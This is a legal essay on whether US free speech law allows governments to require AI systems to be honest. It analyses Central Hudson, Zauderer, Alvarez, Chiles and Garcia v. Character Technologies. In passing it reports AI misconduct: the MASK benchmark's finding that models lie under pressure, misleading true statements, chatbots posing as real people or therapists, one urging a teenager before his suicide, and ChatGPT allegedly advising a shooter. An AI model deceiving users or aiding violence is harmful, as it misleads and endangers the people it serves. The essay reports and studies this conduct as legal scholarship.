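# Can governments legally require AI systems to be honest? Free speech law and the output of AI

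## What an honesty requirement would regulate and how courts test it

Honesty requirements for artificial intelligence, broadly defined, are legal rules that require an AI system or the company behind it to tell the truth, avoid deceiving people or disclose facts about the system. In the United States, these rules are subject to the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. The amendment binds Congress, federal agencies, states and cities, but not private companies. A company can therefore choose to make its chatbot more truthful without raising a constitutional question, but a state order requiring it to do so raises several.

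Part of the difficulty is that many people's choices shape an AI system's output, meaning the text, sound or images a user receives, but none of those people wrote it. A developer trains a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. The developer then shapes the model's behaviour with example answers, human ratings and automatic scoring. A deployer, the company that offers the model to users, can add standing instructions of its own.

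### Truthfulness, honesty and non-deception

A truthfulness requirement forbids false outputs, regardless of what the system represents as true or what its maker knew. An honesty requirement, in the strict sense, forbids a system from asserting what it internally represents as false. A non-deception requirement forbids creating false beliefs in users, whether through false statements or misleading true ones.

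Suppose a person who takes a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether a common painkiller is safe for them, and it is not, because the two drugs together can cause dangerous bleeding. A model trained on outdated text might represent the painkiller as safe and say so, which is wrong but honest. If a company that sells a rival painkiller deploys the same model and instructs it to warn customers off this one, the chatbot might answer that the painkiller is dangerous. That happens to be true, but the answer is dishonest because it contradicts what the model represents. A better-informed model might say only that millions of people take this painkiller every year without trouble, which is accurate but could mislead the user into taking it.

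| Answer | Truthfulness | Honesty | Non-deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is safe," from a mistaken model | Broken | Met | Broken, unless the rule requires intent |
| "It is dangerous," from a model that represents it as safe | Met | Broken | Met, as far as the drug goes |
| "Millions take it without trouble" | Met | Met | Broken |

Researchers made these distinctions before legislators took an interest. *Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal for standards of this kind, formally defines two of them. A system is truthful if, for every statement S, stating S implies that S is true, and honest if stating S implies that the system believes S. The painkiller answer in the last row is an example of what *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of language models' indifference to truth, calls "paltering", the use of literally true statements to mislead.

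The obvious problem with the honesty rule is the word "believing". In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) offered a workable substitute. They asked a model the same factual question three times in neutral terms, added two indirect yes-or-no questions, and treated consistent answers as the model's belief. They then put the model under pressure, for instance by asking for a press statement that would benefit from a falsehood, and counted any answer that contradicted the belief as a lie. Across 27 models, none later than early 2025, the computing power used in training correlated strongly with accuracy (0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). The individual scores are long out of date, but the difference between accuracy and honesty matters for anyone drafting a law, because a statute that checked only factual accuracy would have rewarded those developers for building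 bigger models and done nothing about lying.

The method would have weak points as evidence in court. It covers outright falsehoods but not omissions, so the answer about millions of users would pass. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic verdict on lying 86.4% of the time, so the two disagreed in roughly one case in seven.

*Truthful AI* favoured a truthfulness standard over an honesty standard partly because a developer who wanted a system that could lie undetected might build one so opaque that nobody could establish what it believed. It proposed targeting "negligent" falsehoods, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have determined this. Regulators would not need to look inside the model, but somebody would have to decide what is true. *Truthful AI* concedes that a government could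 capture the body making those decisions and use it for propaganda or censorship, which is much the same fear that First Amendment law developed around.

### Forms the demand can take

Legislators have at least four ways to write such a rule. The bluntest is a ban on false outputs, either on every topic or on one, such as elections. A ban on deceptive practices depends on the impression a business leaves on its customers, so a business can violate it without saying anything false. The main federal example is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices.

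A required disclosure makes a company say something rather than forbidding it to speak. California's Assembly Bill 2013, one of the laws that Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) discuss in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. The last form is a condition on government purchases, under which an agency buys only models that meet its standard. Officials have more freedom here than a regulator has, because no company has to sell to the government and a customer may ordinarily specify what it wants. That freedom still has limits, and in 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a federal rule that made certain health groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution before they could receive grants.

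Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, also affects who can be sued. Under it, courts cannot treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, which protects websites from most suits over what their users post. Because the protection covers only other people's content, it is doubtful that it protects a company from suits over text its own model generated.

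### Coverage comes first

A court facing a free speech challenge first decides whether the law regulates speech at all, a question lawyers call coverage, and then decides which test the law must pass. A law that regulates conduct usually gets rational-basis review, which requires the government to show only that the law is a reasonable means to a legitimate end. Governments therefore like to describe their rules as rules about conduct.

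The Supreme Court considered a state's description of speech as treatment in *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on 31 March 2026. Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk, sued, and the lower courts upheld the law as a regulation of professional treatment. The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one and sent the case back for more rigorous review. The majority reasoned that labelling speech a treatment does not turn it into conduct.

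*Chiles* still allows two kinds of rules that affect speech incidentally. A government may restrict speech that is bound up with separately unlawful conduct, such as an offer to sell contraband. It may also restrict conduct for reasons unrelated to any message, as when a ban on outdoor fires stops someone from burning a flag. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, adds that speech and conduct can be hard to tell apart and that the Court has not often used this doctrine to uphold a law. Most honesty rules fit neither category, since an official has to read the output to know whether anyone broke the rule. If a false answer is speech, calling it a "product defect" would not make the rule fit. Whether AI output is speech remains an open question, though *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that the First Amendment does apply to AI-generated content.

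### Strict scrutiny

Once speech is covered, the default for a content-based law, one that applies to speech because of what it says, is strict scrutiny. Courts presume the law unconstitutional, and the government carries the burden of proving two things:

1. The law serves a compelling interest, which means one of the highest order and not merely a sensible policy.
2. The law is narrowly tailored to that interest, so that it does not restrict speech it could have left alone.

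Few laws pass this test. Laws that discriminate by viewpoint, favouring one opinion over another, are even less likely to pass, and the Court in *Chiles* found that Colorado's statute did this. The law let Chiles support a client through gender transition but not help a client who hoped to change his or her identity or orientation.

A general truthfulness requirement is content-based on its face, but it need not discriminate by viewpoint, since "do not state falsehoods" applies to every side of an argument. It comes closer to viewpoint discrimination when officials choose a disputed question and announce the correct answer, and a developer challenging the rule would try to show that they had done so.

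### Central Hudson and commercial speech

Advertising gets less protection. In December 1973, with fuel short, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric utilities to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity. The shortage eased, but in 1977 the commission extended the ban in the name of conservation. It still allowed "informational" advertisements that encouraged customers to shift their consumption to off-peak hours. Central Hudson Gas & Electric lost in three New York courts and won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980), which set out a test with four steps:

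1. The speech must concern lawful activity and must not be misleading. If it fails here, the First Amendment does not protect it.
2. The government must have a substantial interest.
3. The law must directly advance that interest.
4. The law must be no more extensive than necessary to serve it.

Nobody claimed that the utility's advertisements were misleading, and the justices accepted that both energy conservation and fair electricity rates were substantial interests. They found the ban's connection to fair rates too tenuous, but agreed that it advanced conservation, because the company would hardly have fought the ban unless it expected advertising to raise sales. The order failed the last step of the test because it restricted too much speech. For example, it stopped the utility from promoting the heat pump, which might have saved energy. The commission also had not shown that a milder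 rule, such as requiring advertisements to state a product's relative efficiency, would fail.

The first step of the test matters most for honesty rules, because a government may ban misleading commercial speech outright. The Court gave two reasons for allowing governments to regulate content this way. Sellers know their own products and can check their claims, and the profit motive makes them likely to keep advertising even if the rules are somewhat too broad. Both reasons apply to an AI company that advertises its chatbot as free of errors.

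They fit a chatbot's answer about the causes of a war much less well. The core of commercial speech is speech that proposes a transaction, and charging for the answer doesn't make it that, since publishers also charge for newspapers. Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the result in *Central Hudson*, warned against a wider definition based on the speaker's wish for money, remarking that even Shakespeare may have written for pay. The painkiller answer looks much like an advertisement if the chatbot belongs to a pharmacy that sells the pill, but more like a page in a medical handbook if it comes from a general-purpose assistant with nothing to sell.

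### Forced speech: Barnette and Zauderer

American courts also treat a law that orders a company to speak as a restriction on speech. Such a law may seem milder than New York's order to keep quiet, because the company can still say everything else it wants to. The courts' reason for treating it as a restriction goes back to West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette, a 1943 case about schoolchildren.

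In January 1942, West Virginia's Board of Education required all public school pupils to salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance. Jehovah's Witnesses refused because they read the Book of Exodus as forbidding them to bow to images. Schools expelled their children, officials threatened to send some of them to reformatories, and parents faced fines and up to thirty days in jail. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled its own three-year-old decision and held the compulsory salute unconstitutional. The justices reasoned that a constitution that protects a person's right to speak his own mind can hardly leave officials free to make him "utter what is not in his mind". They thought that forcing someone to affirm a belief requires, if anything, more urgent grounds than silencing him. They also worried that an official with power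 to prescribe a patriotic statement would have power to amend it.

The pledge was a statement of belief, but governments far more often compel statements of fact. Chen (2022), in *Compelled Speech and the Regulatory State*, collects everyday examples: restaurants must post inspection grades, doctors must explain the risks of a procedure, and food producers must list ingredients. If courts held all of these requirements to the standard for flag salutes, little consumer law would survive.

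The Court explained why they need not in the case of Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Columbus, Ohio. In 1982 he advertised in 36 Ohio newspapers for women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The advertisement included a drawing of the device and promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees. More than 200 people inquired, and he filed suits for 106 women. Ohio's disciplinary authorities objected to the drawing, to the legal advice in the text, and to the failure to mention that a client who lost might still owe court costs, which a layman would not distinguish from fees.

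The U.S. Supreme Court's *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985) threw out the first two objections and upheld the third. A government may require a disclosure in commercial speech if:

1. the required statement is purely factual;
2. it is uncontroversial;
3. it concerns the terms on which the speaker offers the product or service;
4. it is reasonably related to the government's interest in preventing deception;
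5. it is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

The justices explained this leniency by reasoning that advertising is protected because its information is valuable to consumers, so an advertiser's interest in withholding a fact is "minimal". Ohio did not have to survey readers to prove that the advertisement misled them, or show that no less restrictive rule would work. Justice William Brennan, dissenting in part, thought the majority had exaggerated the difference between compelling speech and suppressing it. He wanted the state to show that its disclosure requirement directly served a substantial interest, which is close to the *Central Hudson* test.

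His view has gained support. Courts now disagree about how far the lenient test applies beyond misleading advertisements. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that, as of June 2026, the question was before the federal appeals court for the western states in an appeal over California's training-data law.

### False statements the government may punish

Falsehood alone does not remove protection. The lead opinion in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) quotes it, denied that the Court had ever endorsed such a "categorical rule". What governments may punish is a short list of particular falsehoods, each with conditions of its own:

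- Fraud is a knowingly false statement of an important fact, made so that someone will rely on it, who does so and loses by it.
- Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages a person's reputation. Public figures must also prove actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.
- Perjury is a knowingly false statement under oath about something that matters to the proceeding.

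False commercial advertising is also unprotected, under the first step of *Central Hudson*. The Court in *Chiles* stressed that the historic exceptions are few and narrow, and refused to let Colorado merge several into a broader one for substandard professional advice. A legislature therefore could not safely combine the exceptions for fraud, defamation and perjury into a general power to regulate false AI output.

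Sunstein (2024) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* that speech unprotected when it comes from a person is equally unprotected when it comes from AI. He imagines a man who asks ChatGPT for a libellous statement about a neighbour and posts the result. A court could treat him like anyone else who repeats a libel, and a central question would be whether he knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was. But Sunstein doubts that a legislature could simply ban generative AI from producing unprotected speech, because the law on what is unprotected is so intricate that the ban might be unconstitutionally vague.

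Jones is the easy case because he has a state of mind. When a chatbot produces a false accusation in response to a user's innocent question, people at the company may not have known about it until the complaint arrived. Courts have long experience determining what a person knew, but very little determining what a model represented as false, or whether that counts as the knowledge of the company that built it.

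## Whose speech is a chatbot's answer? Garcia v. Character Technologies

First Amendment rights belong to people and to the organisations they form, so a company challenging an honesty requirement has to show whose rights it would restrict. Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando, Florida, was probably the first American judge to face that question directly about a chatbot, in a case concerning the death of a fourteen-year-old boy.

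### The suit and the defence

Character.AI is an app where users talk to chatbots called Characters, which play fictional people, celebrities, teachers and so on. Character Technologies built the underlying model and ran the app, so it was both developer and deployer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida was deciding whether to dismiss the suit at the outset, so it had to accept the plaintiff's factual allegations as true. Its account of events therefore comes from the complaint and was never tested at trial.

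Sewell Setzer III downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages twelve and over. Its Characters stammered, said "uhm" and displayed the three dots of someone typing, and many of them insisted, when asked, that they were real people. One he talked to presented itself as a licensed therapist. He spent most of his time with Characters from *Game of Thrones* and wrote in a journal that he had fallen in love with one. He withdrew from his family and quit the school basketball team. On 28 February 2024 he asked that Character what she would say if he came home to her right now. She urged him to come, and he took his own life moments later.

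His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's model and supplied its cloud computing. Her claims included negligence, a defective product and failure to warn. Her claim under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act came closest to a non-deception requirement. She brought it partly because Characters claimed to be real people and some carried labels such as "Psychologist".

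The defendants answered that the First Amendment barred the entire suit. American courts treat an award of damages under state law as a government restriction on speech, which is why newspapers can raise the First Amendment in libel suits. The company based its defence on users' right to receive the Characters' words, whoever the speaker was, rather than on its own right to speak. It quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the amendment "is written in terms of 'speech,' not speakers", according to the National Constitution Center.

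The law professor Eric Goldman saw an advantage in this choice. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), he pointed out that a company that avoids calling itself the publisher of a chatbot's words can still deny being the publisher if someone sues it for libel. But he also thought the company had given up some of its best arguments. It was left defending a boy's right to receive messages that had allegedly harmed him.

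### Conway's order

On 21 May 2025 Conway let most of the suit go ahead, but she agreed with the defendants that they could rely on their users' rights. Litigants ordinarily cannot assert somebody else's rights, but the Supreme Court has long made exceptions for sellers. In 1976 it let a beer vendor assert the rights of young male customers in challenging an Oklahoma law that allowed women to buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Conway thought Character Technologies was in much the same position.

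She then held that the defendants had not shown there was any speech for users to receive. They had compared Characters to figures in video games and people on social media. Conway replied that the comparison depended on how a chatbot resembled those media. The Supreme Court protected video games in 2011 because they communicate ideas through dialogue, plot and the player's part in the story. In Conway's view, the defendants had not explained why words "strung together by an LLM", a large language model, were speech.

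She looked for guidance to *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media. Florida and Texas had restricted large platforms' power to remove or demote users' posts, and NetChoice, a trade association, challenged both laws. The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority opinion explained that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. The majority did not decide whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to what each user seems to like.

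Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that opinion and added some hypothetical cases. If a platform's owners decide to exclude posts that support a certain position and write an algorithm to find them, she reasoned, the algorithm carries out a human being's expressive choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked whether, if owners "hand the reins" to an AI tool to remove hateful content and a language model decides what counts as hateful, a person with First Amendment rights has chosen to exclude anything in particular.

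Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the AI tool than like the algorithm with a human choice behind it. Barrett's concurrence offers limited support for that conclusion, because it only raised the question and was discussing the removal of other people's posts, not the composition of new sentences. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), an article from the Washington think tank AEI, identifies another mismatch. Barrett asked whether a human had made an expressive choice, which matters if a company is claiming its own right to speak. But the defendants were claiming a right to listen, and a listener can value a text without knowing what anyone intended by it.

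Conway's ruling is easier to defend because it came before either side had gathered evidence. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, had argued in a brief that she could not settle the First Amendment issues without a factual record. She did not hold that output isn't speech, and she left the defendants free to raise the defence again once there was evidence about how people had built and tuned the model.

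Conway also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". Treating it as a product allows a plaintiff to call it defective. A complaint that a chatbot gave a false answer is about content, so a plaintiff could not easily bring it as a design claim under her approach. Goldman considers the distinction between design and content illusory, because nobody can discuss what is wrong with such an app without discussing what its chatbots say.

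### The refused appeal and the settlement

A defendant in federal court usually has to wait until the end of a case to appeal. The trial judge can allow an earlier appeal on a debatable question of law if the answer might end the case sooner, and Character Technologies asked Judge Conway to allow one. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, filed a supporting brief with the Center for Democracy and Technology. FIRE (2025), a free speech organisation, filed another, warning that early rulings on a new technology tend to last and citing a 1997 decision on Section 230 that hundreds of later courts followed.

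In July 2025, Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the suit would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the appeals court would have to examine the factual allegations as well as a point of law.

In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, as did families who had brought similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, and *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports no admission of liability in the court filings. The court dismissed the case and, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or show good cause for reopening the case. No higher court reviewed the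 May 2025 order, which other judges may find persuasive but need not follow.

### A false answer with three possible authors

Character Technologies both developed and deployed its chatbot, which hid some of the difficulty of deciding whose speech an answer is. Suppose instead that a developer licenses a general-purpose model to a company that installs gas boilers. The company puts the model on its website as a heating adviser and instructs it to tell customers that heat pumps stop working below freezing. That is false, and the model would answer correctly without the instruction. A homeowner asks about heat pumps and receives the false claim, along with the wrong figure for his town's heat pump subsidy, an error nobody intended. He asks the chatbot to turn the answer into a letter to the local newspaper opposing the subsidy, and he sends it.

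Now suppose the state fines companies for every false output and requires chatbots to include an official statement about heat pumps whenever the subject comes up. Whether either rule survives a free speech challenge depends largely on whose speech the chatbot's answer is.

### The developer's speech

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, compare an AI company to a newspaper publisher. The publisher hires reporters and sets up procedures to print reliable news, much as the developer selects training text and uses human ratings to get reliable answers. They see no reason for the law to treat the developer worse because it works through algorithms. Volokh had earlier defended search engines similarly in a white paper that Google commissioned. FIRE added that appeals courts protect the process of making speech as well as the result, citing, among other cases,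 a ruling on tattooing by the federal appeals court for the western states.

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that the comparison overlooks what customers are paying for. A newspaper's publisher has particular things to say, whereas a general-purpose model is valuable because it can produce almost any text, including much that its makers have never thought about and plenty that they would reject. Salib likens the developer to a parent, who influences how a child talks without becoming the author of what the child says.

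Volokh and colleagues concede that the people at the company have not written the output and usually have not seen it. They also concede that not every decision affecting a company's speech can count as speech, because then even hiring and firing would qualify. But they reply that developers deliberately train models to produce some kinds of content and avoid others, and that some developers give the model written principles to follow.

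That reply works for only some outputs. If a developer instructs its model to present both sides of the abortion debate, an answer that does so carries out a human decision about content, like the algorithm in Barrett's example that excludes a certain position. Nobody at the developer made such a decision about the town's subsidy. At most, people there decided that answers should be accurate, and the model generated the specific content. A newspaper owner may give staff an equally general instruction, but a human reporter with rights of her own fills in the details.

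If courts accepted the newspaper comparison for every output, the state's fine would be hard to defend under *Alvarez*, because it would punish the developer for an innocent mistake about a matter of public interest without proof that the developer knew of the error or that anyone was harmed by it. The developer could also challenge the official statement as compelled speech, since the state would be forcing it to publish the state's words, much as West Virginia forced pupils to recite the pledge.

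An honesty requirement in the strict sense would fit poorly with this view, because it would judge the company's speech by what the *model* represents. Developers may also have mixed feelings about winning the argument, because a company that claims an answer as its own speech would also be responsible for it if it defames someone.

### The deployer's speech

The boiler company has a much simpler claim to the sentence about heat pumps, because it decided what customers should hear and used the model to tell them. Volokh and colleagues think the case for human authorship is stronger for systems that people build on top of general models than for the general models themselves, especially when a small group has carefully shaped the output to reflect its own views.

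But most deployers write very little. Users of Character.AI could create their own Characters by supplying a name, a description and a definition, but according to Garcia's complaint, the results still depended mainly on the company's programming and training data. The boiler company likewise supplied an instruction, and the model generated everything else. Volokh and colleagues expect that courts would get into murky factual disputes if they tried to measure the degree of human involvement. Considering each statement separately would help, because a judge can attribute the false claim about heat pumps to the boiler company without deciding who wrote the rest of the conversation.

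Authorship would give the company little protection. The company makes the claim to sell boilers, so a court would probably treat it as commercial speech, and misleading commercial speech gets no First Amendment protection under the first step of the *Central Hudson* test. The state could fine the company under an ordinary consumer protection statute, without a special AI law. It could probably also require the company to disclose a plain fact about its competitors' products, if a court applied the lenient *Zauderer* test.

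The outcome changes if a campaign group that opposes the subsidy runs the same chatbot with the same instruction. The chatbot's false claim is then part of a political argument by a group that sells nothing. The group could claim full First Amendment protection against the fine and challenge the official statement as compelled speech. A statute that applied one truthfulness requirement to all deployers might therefore be valid against the boiler company but not the campaign group, even though users of both chatbots would read the same sentence.

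### The user's speech

Sunstein is among those who focus on the speech rights of the person who prompts the model. In the example, the letter becomes the homeowner's speech once he signs and sends it, as it would if a friend had drafted it for him. The state could not fine him for an honest mistake in a letter to the editor about a local subsidy.

The answer he received earlier is harder to call his speech. People consult a chatbot because they want something they do not already have, and Salib argues that the reply is no more the asker's speech than a human adviser's reply would be. FIRE responds that users guide the output through repeated prompts, making the result collaborative. That describes someone who spends an evening reworking a poem with a chatbot better than someone who types one question about heating.

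Volokh and colleagues offer a defence that does not depend on the user being the author. Several federal appeals courts have recognised a right to film the police in public. The person filming is not yet saying anything, but courts protect the filming because it allows him to say something later. A chatbot can likewise help someone prepare a letter or a speech.

A general truthfulness requirement would hinder users who have good reasons to want falsehoods. A novelist may need dialogue for a convincing liar, and a student debater may have to argue a case she thinks is wrong. Legislators could exempt fiction and role play, but Sewell Setzer's conversations were role play, and his mother thought the danger lay there.

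Compelled speech doctrine would protect the user only occasionally. The homeowner would have a good claim if the model inserted the state's official statement into his letter and he could not remove it. If he could delete it before sending, he would be much freer than the pupils in *Barnette*. When he only reads an answer on a screen, the state is not making him say anything.

### Nobody's speech, but somebody's right to listen

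Character Technologies relied on the rights of listeners, the argument that Volokh and colleagues also consider the strongest. The Supreme Court has often protected the audience for speech even when the speaker's own rights were doubtful or absent. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the addressees' rights and did not need to decide whether a foreign government had any. Dead people have no constitutional rights, but Americans surely have a right to read Aristotle. Under this argument, readers have the same interest in a chatbot's output if they can learn from it.

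Lawrence Lessig, another law professor, disputes this in *The First Amendment Does Not Protect Replicants*, an essay that predates ChatGPT. He argues that speech an algorithm originates is not its makers' speech if nobody programmed the substance in advance. On the audience's interest in hearing such speech, he cites a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on certain foreigners' campaign spending, even though American voters might have wanted to hear those messages. Volokh and colleagues reply that the case depended on special rules about foreigners in elections and left *Lamont* intact.

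Salib accepts that listeners have an interest but gives it less weight. He distinguishes protected speech, which gets the strictest tests, from activities and tools that merely help people speak, such as listening, theatres and radio waves. Courts let governments regulate these activities and tools more freely. He wants courts to treat AI the same way because he believes laws against catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, would have to restrict outputs broadly and might not survive strict scrutiny.

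Both sides agree that listeners have free speech interests, so the dispute is mainly about how much weight those interests should get. On Salib's view, a truthfulness requirement would typically face intermediate scrutiny, while Volokh and colleagues would apply the same scrutiny as for a requirement imposed on books.

A truthfulness requirement could harm listeners as well as help them. The homeowner wants the correct subsidy figure, but a developer that risks a fine for every error may train its model to refuse questions about subsidies, and then he loses the true answers too. The danger is greater on disputed subjects. Volokh and colleagues imagine a state using neutral-sounding language to restrict what AI may say about abortion, gender identity or climate change. Readers would lose arguments they might have found persuasive because officials had decided those arguments were wrong.

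If the answer belongs to no speaker, compelled speech doctrine doesn't protect anyone. The homeowner who sees the state's official statement has received extra information, but he hasn't been forced to say anything. The developer could object only by claiming again that outputs are its own speech. Listeners' rights are therefore a better defence against bans than against required statements. They would still matter if the state replaced the answer the homeowner wanted with its own, because he would lose something he had a right to receive.

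### Nobody's speech and no protection

Garcia's lawyers argued that the First Amendment did not protect the chatbot's output at all, because no human meant anything by it. They cited a 1983 federal appeals case about Blackie, a talking cat in Augusta, Georgia, whose owners objected to paying for a business licence. The court remarked that the cat was not a person and had no constitutional rights. Judge Conway said the same of Character.AI in a footnote. FIRE and Goldman both protested that nobody had claimed rights for the chatbot, only for the people who made or used it.

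TLPC argued more carefully that a language model produces text by applying statistical methods to its training data, without human intent or expressive purpose. Copyright law already does not protect works that no human created, and the clinic urged courts to apply the same rule under the First Amendment so that legislatures could address harms specific to language models. The comparison is weaker than it looks because copyright rewards authors, while the First Amendment also protects readers.

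Critics worry most about the consequences. Courts would apply only rational-basis review, so the state could easily fine the developer for the wrong subsidy figure and require its own official statement. It could just as easily forbid chatbots to criticise the governor. FIRE warned Conway that her approach would give the government "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. Barthold (2026) similarly argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that treating AI output as speech leads to a better system than letting officials decide which outputs to allow.

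This view creates a particular problem for truthfulness requirements. A state that fines companies for false outputs is treating those outputs as assertions, but if output communicates nothing, like a cloud that happens to be shaped like a dog, it is hard to see how it could be false. The state might answer that instruments can be wrong too. Inspectors fine shopkeepers for inaccurate scales, even though no one considers a scale's readings to be protected speech.

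A federal appeals court considered the comparison with instruments for printed works in 1991, in a case brought by two people who had fallen gravely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that the book's contents were ideas, not a product, and contrasted them with aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass. A chatbot that calculates drug doses is much like a chart, but one that explains the case against a heat pump subsidy is much more like the book. The comparison could therefore support narrow accuracy rules for technical tools, but not a general accuracy rule.

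*Chiles*, which the Supreme Court decided ten months after Conway's order, also makes it riskier for a state to argue that words are not speech. It does not settle whether a chatbot's output is speech, because Kaley Chiles was a person talking to her clients. A state could accept that her words were speech and still deny that a model's are.

### Rulings and motions since Garcia

Barrett's hypotheticals have influenced at least one more case. In August 2026 Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, refused to suspend a California law on what it calls addictive feeds. The law bars online services from showing children personalised recommendations without a parent's consent and by default limits children to an hour of them a day. Meta, YouTube and TikTok argued that choosing what to recommend was expression. Davila found that they had not yet shown this, because their algorithms predicted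 what each user would find engaging and relying on such calculations was "not an expressive judgment". Mike Masnick quotes the ruling in Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) and objects that it builds on a question Barrett never answered.

Davila's reasoning would hurt a developer that trains its model only to keep people talking, since its choices would closely resemble the platforms'. A developer that trains for accuracy, or according to published principles, could say that it applies its own standards, as the platforms in *Moody* did when they removed posts. The ruling is less helpful on whether output is speech at all. People wrote the posts in those feeds, so the feeds contained human speech, whereas a chatbot's answer may have no human author. Like Conway's, the decision is preliminary, and Davila could reach a different view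 with more evidence.

A second Florida case could bring a ruling on chatbots themselves. In April 2025 a gunman at Florida State University killed two people and wounded six. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the dead, sued OpenAI in federal court in Tallahassee in May 2026, in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to prosecutors, ChatGPT had advised the accused man on weapons and on when and where he would find the most people. OpenAI denied wrongdoing. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported that the company asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the man's plans and had no duty to warn anyone.

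Joshi has since responded that the First Amendment cannot shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, which was online by mid-October 2026. No decision appears to have followed by early December. The judge could avoid the constitutional question by ruling that OpenAI owed the victims no duty. A decision about whether the First Amendment covers ChatGPT's output would affect honesty requirements only indirectly, because Joshi's complaint is not that ChatGPT gave the gunman false information. If the advice was accurate, a truthfulness requirement would not have prevented it.

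Related suits are pending in other courts. A survivor of the FSU shooting sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). The state of Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection law. A federal judge sent that case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), so Florida's judges will be the first to hear any free speech defence.

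## A general ban on false AI statements, tested against the Stolen Valor Act case

The broadest honesty law would forbid false AI outputs on every subject. The Supreme Court has never ruled on such a law, but in 2012 it considered the Stolen Valor Act, which banned people from lying about having received military medals, in the case of a man who falsely claimed to have won one. Applying that case to AI assumes that the First Amendment covers AI output. If a court instead accepted the theory that the output is nobody's speech, it would uphold almost any ban.

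### The lie about the medal

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez attended his first public meeting as a board member of a water district in Claremont, California. He introduced himself by falsely claiming to be a retired marine who had been wounded many times and had received the Congressional Medal of Honor, the highest American award for bravery in battle. He had also lied about playing hockey for the Detroit Red Wings and marrying a Mexican starlet. He seems to have lied to gain respect rather than money.

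Prosecutors charged Alvarez under the Stolen Valor Act of 2005, which made it a crime to falsely claim to have received any military medal authorised by Congress. The maximum sentence was six months in prison, or a year if the lie concerned the Medal of Honor. He pleaded guilty but kept the right to challenge the law. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the law violated the First Amendment, but for two different reasons.

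Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote the lead opinion for himself and three others. The government had argued that false statements have no value in themselves, and quoted earlier decisions that seemed to agree. Kennedy replied that those decisions all concerned fraud, defamation or some other harm accompanying the falsehood, whereas this statute "targets falsity and nothing more". Applying strict scrutiny, he accepted that protecting the medal's integrity was a worthy aim, but found that the government had no evidence that lies like Alvarez's lowered the public's opinion of military awards. It also hadn't shown why exposing liars would not be enough. People thought Alvarez was a phony before the FBI investigated him, and once the lie became public, he was ridiculed online and a fellow board member called for him to resign. Kennedy suggested that the government could publish a searchable list of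 recipients, which would not restrict anyone's speech.

Kennedy also worried that if Congress could punish this lie without showing that anyone gained or lost by it, nothing would stop it from making it a crime to lie about an endless list of other subjects. He distinguished lies told to obtain money or a job, which the government may punish.

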